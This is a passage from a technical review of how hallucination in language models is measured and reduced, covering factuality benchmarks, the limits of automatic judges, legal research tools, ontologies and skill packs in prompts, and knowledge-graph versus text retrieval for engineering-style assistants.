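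Models also improve faster on some tests than on others. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% on the Search test and by 35% on the Parametric test. All 15 models on the leaderboard scored below 70% overall. Scores were generally lowest for questions about images, which is a concern for anyone who wants an assistant to read engineering drawings.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the way people use a specialist assistant. It starts conversations from 950 questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and continues them over several turns. The model must cite a source for its factual statements. An automatic judge then searches for the source, opens it, even if it is a PDF, and checks whether it supports the statement. The best combination in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of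 about 30%. Even with search, statements that went beyond a real source remained common. Stronger models have appeared since, but the result explains how a model that looks reliable when it summarises one document can look unreliable when it has to find its own documents and cite them accurately over a long conversation.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A one-line answer needs only one grade, but researchers split longer answers into atomic claims and grade each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this with model-written biographies and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Human graders found support for about 58% of ChatGPT's claims and 71% of those from Perplexity, which used web search.

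The answer about pump P-101 makes five claims. The equipment table supports one of them, so the answer scores 20% against the table. Two are true, so it scores 40% against the facts. The weakness of this measure is that an answer can score well by saying very little. A reply with only the first sentence's claim about the seal would score 100% on both counts.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, correct for this by setting K, the number of true claims a reader would want. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). With K set to 5, the full answer about the pump has a precision and a recall of 0.4 when its claims are checked against the world, so it scores 0.4. The single true claim has a precision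 of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33.

By this measure the longer answer scores higher, although it includes a temperature limit that is 30 degrees too high and a service bulletin that does not exist. Both methods weight every claim equally, so a useful remark about mineral oil offsets a dangerous error. The current version of Artificial Analysis's legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, is stricter. Graders compare each document that a model produces with the source files, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. That rule suits engineering better, but someone must decide which errors are material.

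### What automatic judges get wrong

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so researchers usually use a language model as the judge. Wei and colleagues' judge searches Google for each claim and uses the results to decide whether the claim is supported. It agreed with human graders on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found the judge right in 76. If that sample is typical, the judge was wrong on at least 7% of all claims, and the humans were wrong on many more.

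A 7% error rate in the judge is tolerable when models make many mistakes, but it becomes a serious problem as those mistakes get rarer. Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. If 40% of a model's claims are wrong, the judge flags 39% of all claims, close to the true rate. If only 4% are wrong, it flags 8.4%, and more than half of the flagged claims are correct. As models improve, the judge's mistakes may therefore account for a growing share of any published error rate.

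Some errors come from the judge's instructions. The grading prompt published by Jackson and colleagues counts "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, because they agree to the last significant figure. It counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28, because the reply gives too much detail. It also accepts a height of 1.75 m for a person who is 1.73 m tall. A judge that follows these examples could grade the same answer about a temperature limit leniently or strictly.

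Changing the judge probably has little effect on the overall ranking. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human graders. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but replacing one judge with another would not reveal a mistake that all judges share.

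Invented references are particularly hard to detect because a judge must be able to look them up. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, Artificial Analysis gives its judges the finished work but not the sources it cites, and tells them to check that citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". An invented reference such as Bulletin SB-77 would pass this check. The rule is sensible for a test of analysis and presentation, but a high score is no evidence that the references are real.

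### When experts grade the answers

Expert grading avoids some of these problems, but it is slow, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow. By manual analysis, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. In a separate experiment, programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time, and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time because it was thorough and well written.

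In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), scientists compared answers to questions about research literature in fields including biomedicine and neuroscience. Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented between 78% and 90% of its citations, and the scientists preferred its answers to those of human experts only 32% of the time. With the OpenScholar retrieval system, they preferred GPT-4o's answers 70% of the time. Retrieval clearly helped, but the programming experiment is a reason for caution about these preferences, since readers can prefer an answer without noticing its errors. Both studies tested old models, so their error rates are out of date. Readers' failure to notice errors is less likely to have changed.

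Magesh and colleagues' 2024 study of legal research tools is the best-known test of products that companies sold as reliable because they retrieve sources. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for one such product, Lexis+ AI. The researchers preregistered their questions and methods, put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded the answers by hand. Two graders who independently assessed the same answers agreed on about 85% of them, even though they were specialists working from a clear definition.

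| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 17% | Over 60% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 43% | 8% |

The commercial tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so in one-sixth to one-third of their answers. The advertising could have been accurate in a narrow sense, because an answer can link to a real case that doesn't support its claim.

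Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate by the lawyers' definition, but Lexis gave three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI searches a smaller collection of material that lawyers at Thomson Reuters write and maintain, which helps explain why so many of its answers were incomplete. The curated collection did not make its remaining answers more reliable than those from Lexis. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis.

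## Does adding expert knowledge to the prompt or the training help?

A curated collection like the one Ask Practical Law AI uses helps only if the system finds the right passage in it. A more direct approach is to write down the facts that a model tends to get wrong and put the relevant one in the prompt. Kitware, which develops the visualisation program ParaView, built an engineering assistant that works this way. Its researchers then removed the expert knowledge and measured what changed, a test called an ablation.

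### A small ontology and a fixed set of tools

Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, describe an assistant that analyses simulation results in two fields. One is computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which simulates the flow of air or water around objects. The other is topological data analysis, which finds the peaks, troughs and saddle points in a set of measurements and separates them from numerical noise. An expert in each field wrote a small ontology as a data file. The CFD file has about 30 entries, including this one (reworded here) for flow separation, in which air stops following the surface of a wing:

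| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Flow separation |
| Indicators | Skin friction crosses zero; the air next to the surface flows backwards |
| Tools | show_forces, show_boundary_layer |
| Follow-ups | Examine boundary-layer profiles; check for a transition upstream |
| Significance | More pressure drag, less lift, possible start of a stall |

The 60-line topology file describes four types of feature and gives the order of steps in common analyses, such as removing noise before looking for peaks. Neither file contains logical rules that a reasoner could use to derive new facts, so both are closer to a curated knowledge base than to an OWL ontology.

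The assistant works in a loop:

1. **Plan.** The model reads a question such as "is there flow separation on the upper surface?", consults the ontology and chooses which tools to run, and in what order.
2. **Execute.** The tools, which are ordinary programs with fixed procedures, analyse the data and return numbers.
3. **Interpret.** The model receives the numbers with the relevant ontology entry and explains them. It may propose a further analysis, which starts the loop again.

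The model never writes ParaView code. It can only choose from a list of tools (38 in one configuration), so it cannot call a function that does not exist. It can still get a tool's inputs wrong. In one trial, a model entered the field name "Pressure" when the field was named "p" in the data file, and the tool returned nothing.

### What changed when the researchers removed the ontology

Lee and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini and compared its choice of tools with experts' answers. The ontology made no measurable difference to which tools the model chose, probably because each tool's description already explained its purpose. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that models without an ontology often get prerequisites wrong, for example by analysing a field before removing its noise. The ablation does not support this claim, but it measured precision and recall, which usually ignore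 the order of the steps.

Interpretation improved a great deal. On 34 questions about the meaning of results, accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.91 when the prompt contained the relevant fact. The gain depended on how the fact reached the model. (The counts in the last column follow from the accuracies.)

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No ontology | 0.41 | 14 |
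| The whole ontology, in reply to a lookup | 0.56 | 19 |
| A tool response in which it had to find the fact | 0.74 | 25 |
| Only the relevant fact, in the prompt | 0.91 | 31 |

Adding the single fact corrected 18 errors and introduced one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the whole ontology produced only five more correct answers than using no ontology, so it is less certain that it helped.

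Many of the corrected errors concerned the shape factor, H, the ratio of two measures of the thickness of the boundary layer, which is the thin layer of slower air next to a surface. H is about 1.4 in turbulent flow, about 2.6 in smooth (laminar) flow and above 3 where the flow has separated. Without the ontology, GPT-4o-mini classified both laminar and separated flow as turbulent. An engineer who relied on that answer could miss the start of a stall. With the ranges in the prompt, the model only had to match each value to a range, and it almost always chose the right one.

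These ranges are not always enough. In a simulation of a wing, the boundary-layer tool returned an H of about 2, which fits neither turbulent nor laminar flow. Lee and colleagues checked another quantity and found that the flow was turbulent, but that the mesh had only three or four cells across the layer, too few for a reliable H. The ranges apply only when the mesh is adequate, just as a temperature limit for EPDM applies only to a particular liquid. If an entry omits such a condition, a model can confidently make a mistake.

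The ontology's structure can't explain the difference between 0.56 and 0.91, because the whole ontology contained the same fact in the same format. No reasoner was involved either. The most likely explanation is that the model needed the right fact in front of it and would have done as well with an ordinary sentence. Lee and colleagues did not test this. A control would give the model the same ranges in plain prose and, in another run, a true but irrelevant entry of the same length.

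The results come from one older model and 34 questions. A newer model may already know the shape-factor ranges, which would leave less to correct. The ontology also helps only with the topics it covers. The CFD file covers flow around objects such as wings, so if an engineer asks about combustion, the system falls back on the model's unconstrained reasoning.

### Do newer models still benefit?

Newer models still gain from expert guidance on tasks that require specialist procedures. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without "skills", which are packs of written instructions and reference material. Human-curated packs raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points for agents running Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures measure completed tasks, and a model can fail a task without stating anything false, so they are only weak evidence about hallucination.

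The benchmark also included a control that the Kitware study lacked, in which the same agents wrote their own packs and then used them. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than those of agents with no pack at all. The right format was therefore not enough to make a document helpful; it also had to contain something that the model could not have written itself.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on such skills, reports that short, focused material also worked better in an earlier version of the benchmark. Packs of moderate length raised success by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9. The review offers its explanations only as hypotheses, since the packs may have differed in more than length.

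### Finding the relevant fact

If one relevant fact works best, the assistant needs a way to select it. In Kitware's system, each tool result includes a hint that names the relevant ontology entry, so the lookup is simple. Most assistants have to search a collection using the user's own words, and the collection may contain nothing useful.

Labre (2026) ran into both problems with mathematics in *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference*. OpenMath is a standard that defines mathematical symbols so that programs can exchange formulas. Its entry for the greatest common divisor has a short description and formal properties such as gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a). Labre's system extracts the concepts from a problem, searches 1,040 entries, scores the relevance of the best candidates from 0 to 1 and adds about three of them to the prompt, which tells the model to use the definitions if they are relevant.

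Of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, only 24.2% had a definition that scored at least 0.5. For 65.8%, the best score was below 0.2. Many of the poor matches were word problems about topics like ages or earnings, for which OpenMath has no vocabulary.

With one attempt per problem, the effect depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, did better with the definitions at every relevance threshold. Gemma2-9B did slightly worse when the test included poorly matched problems and better when it included only well-matched ones. Gemma2-2B, the smallest model, did worse at every threshold.

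Labre concludes that relevant definitions help and irrelevant ones do harm. But raising the relevance threshold also changes which problems are in the test, which weakens the evidence for this. The conclusion also does not explain why the smallest model's losses grew as the definitions became more relevant. Some of the subsets are tiny, and a reported fall of 11.1 points in number theory is one problem in nine. When the models had up to five attempts, all three did better with the definitions on the full set. But a problem counted as solved if any attempt matched the known answer, which a user doesn't have. A cleaner test would give the model the same problem three times, with a relevant definition, an irrelevant one and none.

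Even a well-matched definition may not contain what the model is missing. A model that fails a competition problem about common divisors has probably already learned that gcd(a, b) equals gcd(b, a), but it lacks a way to solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, had the shape-factor ranges wrong, and the ontology entry gave the correct ones.

A narrow extract can also make a model omit things it would otherwise have said. In *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026), ten models answered questions about an ontology with and without extracts from it in the prompt. In 760 cases, the extract lacked a name that the correct answer needed. Without an extract, the models supplied the missing name 92 times, and a model acting as judge confirmed that 71 of those answers stated the right relation. With the incomplete extract, they supplied it three times. The prompt told the models to treat the extract as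 authoritative, so some users may want this behaviour, but it can prevent the user from getting a correct answer when a search fails.

Searches often fail when users don't know the ontology's terms. When O'Hare rephrased the questions to avoid those terms, the share of required names that appeared in the extracts fell from 96.4% to 32.8%. For example, a search that matches only words will probably miss the entry for flow separation if someone asks about "air peeling away from the wing".

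### Does the formal notation matter?

When an ontology is small, developers can skip the search and put the whole ontology in the prompt. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pizza Ontology, a well-known teaching example with 100 classes and 800 axioms (formal statements, such as "no meat topping is a vegetable topping"). They asked six models 51 questions and scored each answer by its cosine similarity to a reference answer, which measures how close the two texts' embeddings are. The table gives percentage scores for four of the models, with the ontology written in two of the four notations they tried.

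| Model | Question only | Told to focus on pizza | Ontology in RDF/XML | Ontology in Functional Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 40.5 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.1 | 57.1 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 45.4 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 | 39.7 |

The larger models scored higher with the ontology, while just naming the topic made little difference. Babaei Giglou and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction in hallucinations, but they did not count false statements. One question was whether a particular pizza counts as a cheese pizza, and the reference answer is "Yes". Cosine similarity to that answer is a poor way to judge whether a reply is right. It may also give higher scores to answers that use the ontology's names, since the annotators based the reference answers on the ontology.

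The RDF/XML and Functional Syntax versions of the ontology contain the same knowledge, so a reasoner would draw the same conclusions from either. But Llama-3.3-70B scored 15.5 points lower with Functional Syntax than with RDF/XML, and lower than with no ontology. The models were evidently processing the ontology as text, and some notations are harder to process than others. On six questions that required combining several facts, the same model's score fell from 46.2 to 36.0 with the ontology in RDF/XML. The experiment did not include a plain-English version of the ontology as a control.

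*Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) tested which parts of an ontology help models write queries in SPARQL, the standard language for querying knowledge graphs. With the full ontology in the prompt, the best configuration got every query right. The best result was 81% without the explanatory labels and comments, and 62% with a compact version. Also replacing the meaningful names of classes and properties, which left little more than the structure, lowered it to 19%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the ontology's names, labels and comments.

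Yang, Chen and Gao (2026), in *OA-RAG*, come closest to directly testing structure against content. They generated 900 multiple-choice questions from three large ontologies: the Gene Ontology, FoodOn (food) and SNOMED CT (clinical terms). They left the necessary facts as formal relations in one run, such as "part of → mitotic cell cycle". In another, they removed those relations and wrote the same facts as sentences in the definitions. Some systems retrieved ontology entries as text, while OA-RAG could also query a reasoner.

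| Model and method | Facts as formal relations | Facts as sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no ontology | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, entries retrieved as text | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, OA-RAG with reasoner | 62.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no ontology | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, entries retrieved as text | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, OA-RAG with reasoner | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The figures without an ontology differ slightly because Yang and colleagues dropped a few questions from the second run. Formal structure helped when a program reasoned over it. OA-RAG lost 6 to 10 points when the facts were rewritten as sentences, because its reasoner can't use prose. When a model only read the entries in its prompt, formal structure made little difference, and sentences worked at least as well.

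The particular facts may also matter less than they seem to. O'Hare found that extracts from the ontology raised the quality of answers by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, as judged by a model. O'Hare then altered the extracts in several ways for 57 of the questions. Any well-formed text from the same collection gave better answers than no text, and the results did not establish that the specific content mattered. A relevant topic and vocabulary may account for some of the gain. An AI wrote almost all of the collection, so the result may not carry over to facts that experts have chosen because models get them wrong.

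O'Hare proposes that anyone who reports a large gain from added context should also score a verbatim copy of that context. The ten models named about 27% of the required items without the ontology and about 92% with it, but the copy scored 96%. The models' improvement on this measure could therefore have come just from repeating names in the prompt. Kitware's result is less open to this objection because an entry that lists the shape-factor ranges names every type of flow, and the model still had to choose the right one.

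### Expert rules as code

Some expert knowledge is easier to apply as code than as written instructions. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) interviewed two experts at the engineering company Siemens, one on its simulation analysis software and one on data visualisation. They turned clear rules into Python functions whose reports go into the prompt. One such rule is that a study isn't finished until its objectives have converged, meaning they have settled to stable values. The researchers added the design advice as instructions, such as drawing unconverged objectives with dashed lines and showing no more than two variables on a history plot.

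They compared this agent with a baseline that had the same kind of retrieval but no expert rules. Twelve people with varied technical backgrounds rated the plots from five scenarios from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60 and the baseline 0.85, although the code from both systems always ran. In one scenario, the baseline put 14 parameters on a single plot with an axis so long that the lines carried no information.

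A plot like that is useless, but it is not a false claim, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about hallucination. Ulan uulu and colleagues also added the coded rules, the design instructions and a request-sorting program at the same time. A page of plain advice might have produced most of the gain, since the baseline had no access to the company's conventions for dashed lines. They could test this by giving the baseline the design advice alone and then adding the coded rules. The code probably contributes most where it calculates something that no document contains, such as whether a particular study has converged.

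### Training on questions derived from an ontology

Developers can train a model on expert knowledge instead of putting it in the prompt. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Ontologies with Large Language Models for Enhanced Control Systems*, tried this for chemical process control with T5-base, a small, old language model. They took sentences from a manual for inspectors at the US Food and Drug Administration, extracted the subject, verb and object of each, and matched these to entries in COPE, an ontology of process equipment. They then used templates to turn the results into questions and answers. Each question came with the matching ontology label, and each answer ended by citing an ontology entry. The baseline was the same model with the same settings, trained on the text without the labels.

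| Measure | Baseline | With ontology labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the reference exactly | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Overlap of words with the reference (token F1) | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Longest shared sequence of words (ROUGE-L) | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Share of the ontology entries in the answers that were correct (precision) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Share of the correct ontology entries that the answers included (recall) | 0.09 | 0.26 |
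| Precision and recall combined (F1) | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Answers that cite a valid ontology entry | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.91 | 0.70 |

When asked what an investigator issues during an inspection, the baseline model answered "A detailed report of findings", while the model with the labels correctly named Form FDA 482, the notice of inspection. But fewer than one in ten of the latter model's answers matched the reference exactly.

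The fall in the hallucination rate from 0.91 to 0.70 is weaker evidence of improved accuracy than it appears. Su and colleagues calculate the rate as the average share of nouns in an answer with no matching entry in the ontology. Suppose the plant's ontology had entries for pumps, valves and P-101, but none for rubber or oil. The false statement "Pump P-101 is a valve" would score 0, and the true statement "EPDM rubber swells in mineral oil" would score 1. An ontology of equipment probably lacks many of the nouns in an inspection manual, which may explain why both rates are so high. Scoring the reference answers in the same way would show what rate to expect from correct answers.

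The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training. The model trained with ontology labels also received them as hints during the test, while the baseline did not. It had also been trained to end its answers with ontology citations, which directly raise scores on at least three of the measures. One useful control would be to train with the labels and test without them. Another would be to replace the labels with equally specific phrases from the manual, to separate the ontology's effect from that of a good hint.

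Yang and colleagues compared training and prompting more directly. They tested three versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained on SNOMED CT. On the multiple-choice questions, the trained versions scored between 44.4% and 46.4%. The original model scored 45.1%, and 50.9% when its prompt included retrieved entries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because two thirds of the questions came from ontologies that the trained versions had not been trained on. Training is also slower to correct. If the maker lowers the temperature limit for P-101, somebody can edit the plant's table and the next prompt will contain the new figure, but a model trained on the old figure needs more training.

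## Do knowledge graphs ground answers better than passages of text?

An expert can write 30 ontology entries by hand, but not an entry for every fact in a shelf of standards and manuals. For large collections, developers usually use RAG with passages of text. Alternatively, a program can convert the documents into a knowledge graph, and the assistant can retrieve facts from that. Several studies report better answers with a graph, but often the two systems had different source material or the text search was weak.

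### From documents to triples and back to sentences

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom using Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, describe a system called KG-RAG that answers questions about mobile networks. Operators can divide a 5G network into slices, each suited to one kind of traffic, and the standards give each type of slice a number. KG-RAG converts such standards into text for a prompt in five steps:

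1. A program extracts things and relations from the documents. From the entry for slice type 2, it produces the triple "SST_2 – suitable for – URLLC". (URLLC is traffic that needs very short delays and high reliability.)
2. The program matches the names to an ontology and stores each triple with the document and paragraph it came from.
3. A second program predicts links that the documents do not state. It keeps a prediction only if the ontology permits that kind of relation and the score is high enough, and it marks the link as predicted.
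4. When a user asks a question, a search program discards triples of the wrong kind and ranks the rest, mainly by how close their embeddings are to the question's.
5. Fixed templates turn the best triples into sentences, such as "SST Type 2 is suitable for URLLC applications", which go into the prompt before the question.

The model therefore receives text in either case. Some other systems start from the things named in the question and follow links outwards, so the prompt contains a path of several triples. GraphRAG, a widely used system, divides the graph into groups of closely connected things, has a language model summarise each group, and answers from the summaries.

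### What conversion adds and removes

A graph can connect facts from different documents. Suppose one of the plant's manuals describes P-101 feeding tank T-3, and another describes T-3 feeding the boiler. A text search for what will stop if P-101 fails may miss the second manual, which never mentions P-101. With a graph, a program can follow the two links from P-101 to the boiler. Because the links are named, it can follow "feeds" and ignore "stands next to". Each triple can also include a reference to its source, as can a passage.

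Conversion can also remove the conditions on a fact. Suppose a manual states that P-101 can handle water at 100 °C for up to an hour. An extraction program may reduce this to "P-101 – maximum temperature – 100 °C", without the liquid or the time limit. A model given only the triple cannot recover either condition, and a check against the graph would rate its answer as fully supported.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *EGT-KG* that triples can lose experimental context, qualifiers and quantities. Their system gives each relation its own node, which links to the words that support it and to their place in the original paper. A program uses the graph to find the right passage, and the model then reads the original wording.

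### Fewer hallucinations in a telecom test

Yuan and colleagues tested KG-RAG with GPT-4o-mini on three sets of telecom questions. On average, they report accuracy 14.3% higher than with ordinary RAG and 21.6% higher than with no retrieval. KG-RAG also did better than two more elaborate text systems. The researchers then divided hallucinations into four types:

| Type | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unverifiable | No support in the retrieved triples or in the cited standards or logs |
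| Fabricated | Contradicts an authoritative source, such as a standard |
| Outdated | Relies on a superseded standard or network configuration |
| Off-topic | Does not address the question |

KG-RAG had the lowest rate of the four. But the paper presents these rates only in a chart and does not identify who classified the answers. The definition of "unverifiable" also mentions retrieved triples, which may have favoured KG-RAG because only it had them.

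KG-RAG and the text systems may not have had access to the same facts either. Yuan and colleagues describe graphs built from TeleQnA and ORAN-Bench-13K, the two benchmarks that also supplied the test questions. They do not specify which documents the text systems searched. If the graphs contained answers that the documents lacked, KG-RAG would have scored higher regardless of format.

A separate experiment simulated changes to a live network, such as a new antenna angle. When a program kept the graph up to date, KG-RAG correctly answered 84.0% of questions affected by the changes, compared with 72.1% when it did not. Updating also cut the share of answers that described the old state from 37.8% to 11.4%. This is a good reason to keep a knowledge base current, but both versions used a graph, so the experiment doesn't show whether an equally current set of documents might have done as well.

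Some studies compare answers produced with a knowledge graph to answers produced with no reference material. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model answered 80 questions that each required several facts. Vectara's detector rated 77.5% of its answers as factual when the prompt included entries from Wikidata, and 38.75% when it contained only the question. With a second detector, the figures were 60% and 32.5%. The relevant material helped, but a few paragraphs of text might have helped just as much. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found 12 medical studies that used graphs, and *Ontology-grounded knowledge graphs for mitigating hallucinations in large language models* (Taha, Morsey and Ali, 2026) applies them to clinical questions.

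To show that the graph itself makes the difference, a study has to give the graph system and the text system the same source material and a similar amount of text in the prompt. The judge must be independent of both systems. The text system also needs a good search method, because otherwise the graph may only be compensating for a bad one.

### The same documents in two formats

*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) compares text with graphs built from the same documents. For each question, the model received five retrieved documents, either as text or as a graph that GPT-4o-mini had built from them using GraphRAG. One of the four graph versions used almost the same instructions as the text version, and the other three used different ones.

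| Task | Model | Text | Graph, similar instructions | Best graph version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine facts from several documents | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 84% | 87% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| The same, with 40% noise | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 71% | 78% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 73% | 83% |
| Answer correctly despite false documents | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 1% | 24% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 11% | 35% |

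The graph helped GPT-3.5, the older model, a lot when it had to combine facts. With similar instructions, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the graph than with text. It did better with the graph only when the instructions changed, so better instructions may explain its whole gain. Amamou and colleagues did not test the new instructions with plain text, which would have settled the question.

The results with false documents are more worrying. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of these questions correctly from memory. Documents with false statements reduced its accuracy to 71% when supplied as text and to between 0% and 35% when supplied as graphs. This may be because text contains details that make a false statement look suspicious, whereas a graph presents it as a bare fact, but the experiment did not test this explanation. One graph version reported errors in 100% of cases, compared with 77% for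 text, but every case in this task contained errors, so a model that always reported one would also have scored 100%.

Using a graph did not reliably make the model more likely to decline to answer either, and how often it declined depended heavily on the instructions. When the documents did not contain the answer, GPT-4o-mini declined 43% of the time with a graph and instructions to rely only on the documents, and 13% of the time with a graph and GraphRAG's default instructions. The text version's rate was between the two.

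### Using a graph to find the right passage

The system that Yu and colleagues built avoids some of these problems, because the model reads passages from the original papers. They tested it on 30 papers, most of them about building materials made from soil and biological binders, a subject that small models know little about. It selects passages in four steps:

1. It matches the question to things in the graph, and adds the things one link away to form an expanded question.
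2. It gives each passage a first score, of which 70% is its similarity to the original question and 30% its similarity to the expanded one.
3. It re-ranks the best passages with a final score. The first score counts for 65%, and the similarity between the question and the supporting words stored in the graph counts for 35%.
4. It gives the model the top six passages, shortened to the relevant part where it can locate one.

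Suppose passage A scores 0.6 for the original question, 0.9 for the expanded one and 0.8 for its supporting words. Its final score is 0.65 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) + 0.35 × 0.8, or about 0.73. Passage B scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives about 0.59. This system therefore puts A first, while a plain search would put B first because B is closer to the original question.

This comparison was fairer than most because both systems searched the same papers, gave the model six passages and used the same instructions. If anything, the graph system supplied less text, because shortening the passages cut the average prompt material by 22%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the answers to 40 questions on a scale up to 100, giving most weight to correctness and sound reasoning. The table shows results for the graph whose relation types two materials scientists had defined.

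| Model | Text, scored by GPT-4o | Graph, scored by GPT-4o | Text, scored by Gemini | Graph, scored by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 66.8 | 73.1 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Llama3 8B | 61.4 | 68.8 | 62.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 84.3 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 60.6 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 79.9 |

The graph system scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, and its average gain across all ten was 2.8 points. When a language model chose the relation types instead of the experts, the average gain was 2.1 points, so the experts added little. The two judges' scores for the same Mistral answers differed by 18 points, so gains of two or three points are weak evidence that the graph system is better.

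Most of the gain came from simple factual questions, on which the graph system again won eight of ten comparisons. It won only five on complex questions, which is surprising if a graph's main advantage is connecting facts across documents. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to their program following only one link from each starting point.

They also added the parts of the system one at a time. Expanding the question with related things from the graph raised the average score by 3.3 points when GPT-4o graded the answers and by 1.8 when Gemini did. Re-ranking then lowered GPT-4o's average by 0.7 points and raised Gemini's by 2.0. The results depended heavily on how much weight re-ranking gave the first score. In one set of trials, the system scored 73.5 with a weight of 65%, 68.4 with 50% and 69.1 with 80%. If Yu and colleagues chose this weight using the test questions, the reported gain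 is probably too high.

The graph also helped more when the system had more text to search, at least on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from two paragraphs. When each question came with ten candidate paragraphs, the graph made almost no difference, raising the answers' word overlap with the reference from 0.486 to 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the system had to search all 1,977 paragraphs, the graph raised the score from 0.317 to 0.459, and the share of questions for which the system found both necessary paragraphs rose from 36% to 56%. In a third test, on questions about 281 research papers, the average rose only from 0.159 to 0.168.

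### How much a better text search can do

The text system in these tests used plain vector search, with a single embedding for each passage. Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality*, show how much better than this a text search can be. They compared six methods, none of which used a graph, by running 19,484 questions against the titles and abstracts of 463,971 papers. Each question came from one paper, so they could check whether the search found that paper. The same model then wrote answers from each method's top three results.

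Plain vector search ranked the right paper in its top three for about 47% of questions. A second method had the model reword the question, retrieve ten papers and choose the best three, which raised the figure to about 50%. ColBERT, an older text-search method, reached about 94%. It creates an embedding for every token instead of one for the whole text, finds the closest match in the paper for each token of the question, and adds up the similarities. For a question about "EPDM seals in mineral oil", ColBERT can therefore match each of those terms separately, whereas a single embedding might reflect only that the paper is about seals.

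Better searches led to better answers. A judge's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.60 with plain search, 3.77 with re-ranking and 3.94 with ColBERT. When the search had found the right paper, all six methods produced answers of similar quality. The judge did not see the papers, so its scores are weak evidence about unsupported claims, but the retrieval figures do not depend on the judge. ColBERT also used a different embedding model from the others, which may account for part of its lead.

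These results show that a graph can beat plain vector search without beating good text search. They don't show that ColBERT would beat a graph, because Rathi and colleagues did not include one. The gap between text methods would also probably be much smaller in a collection of 30 papers. Yu and colleagues could test whether their graph beats good text search by replacing their plain search with ColBERT, or by re-ranking passages without the graph's help.

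### Questions about a whole collection

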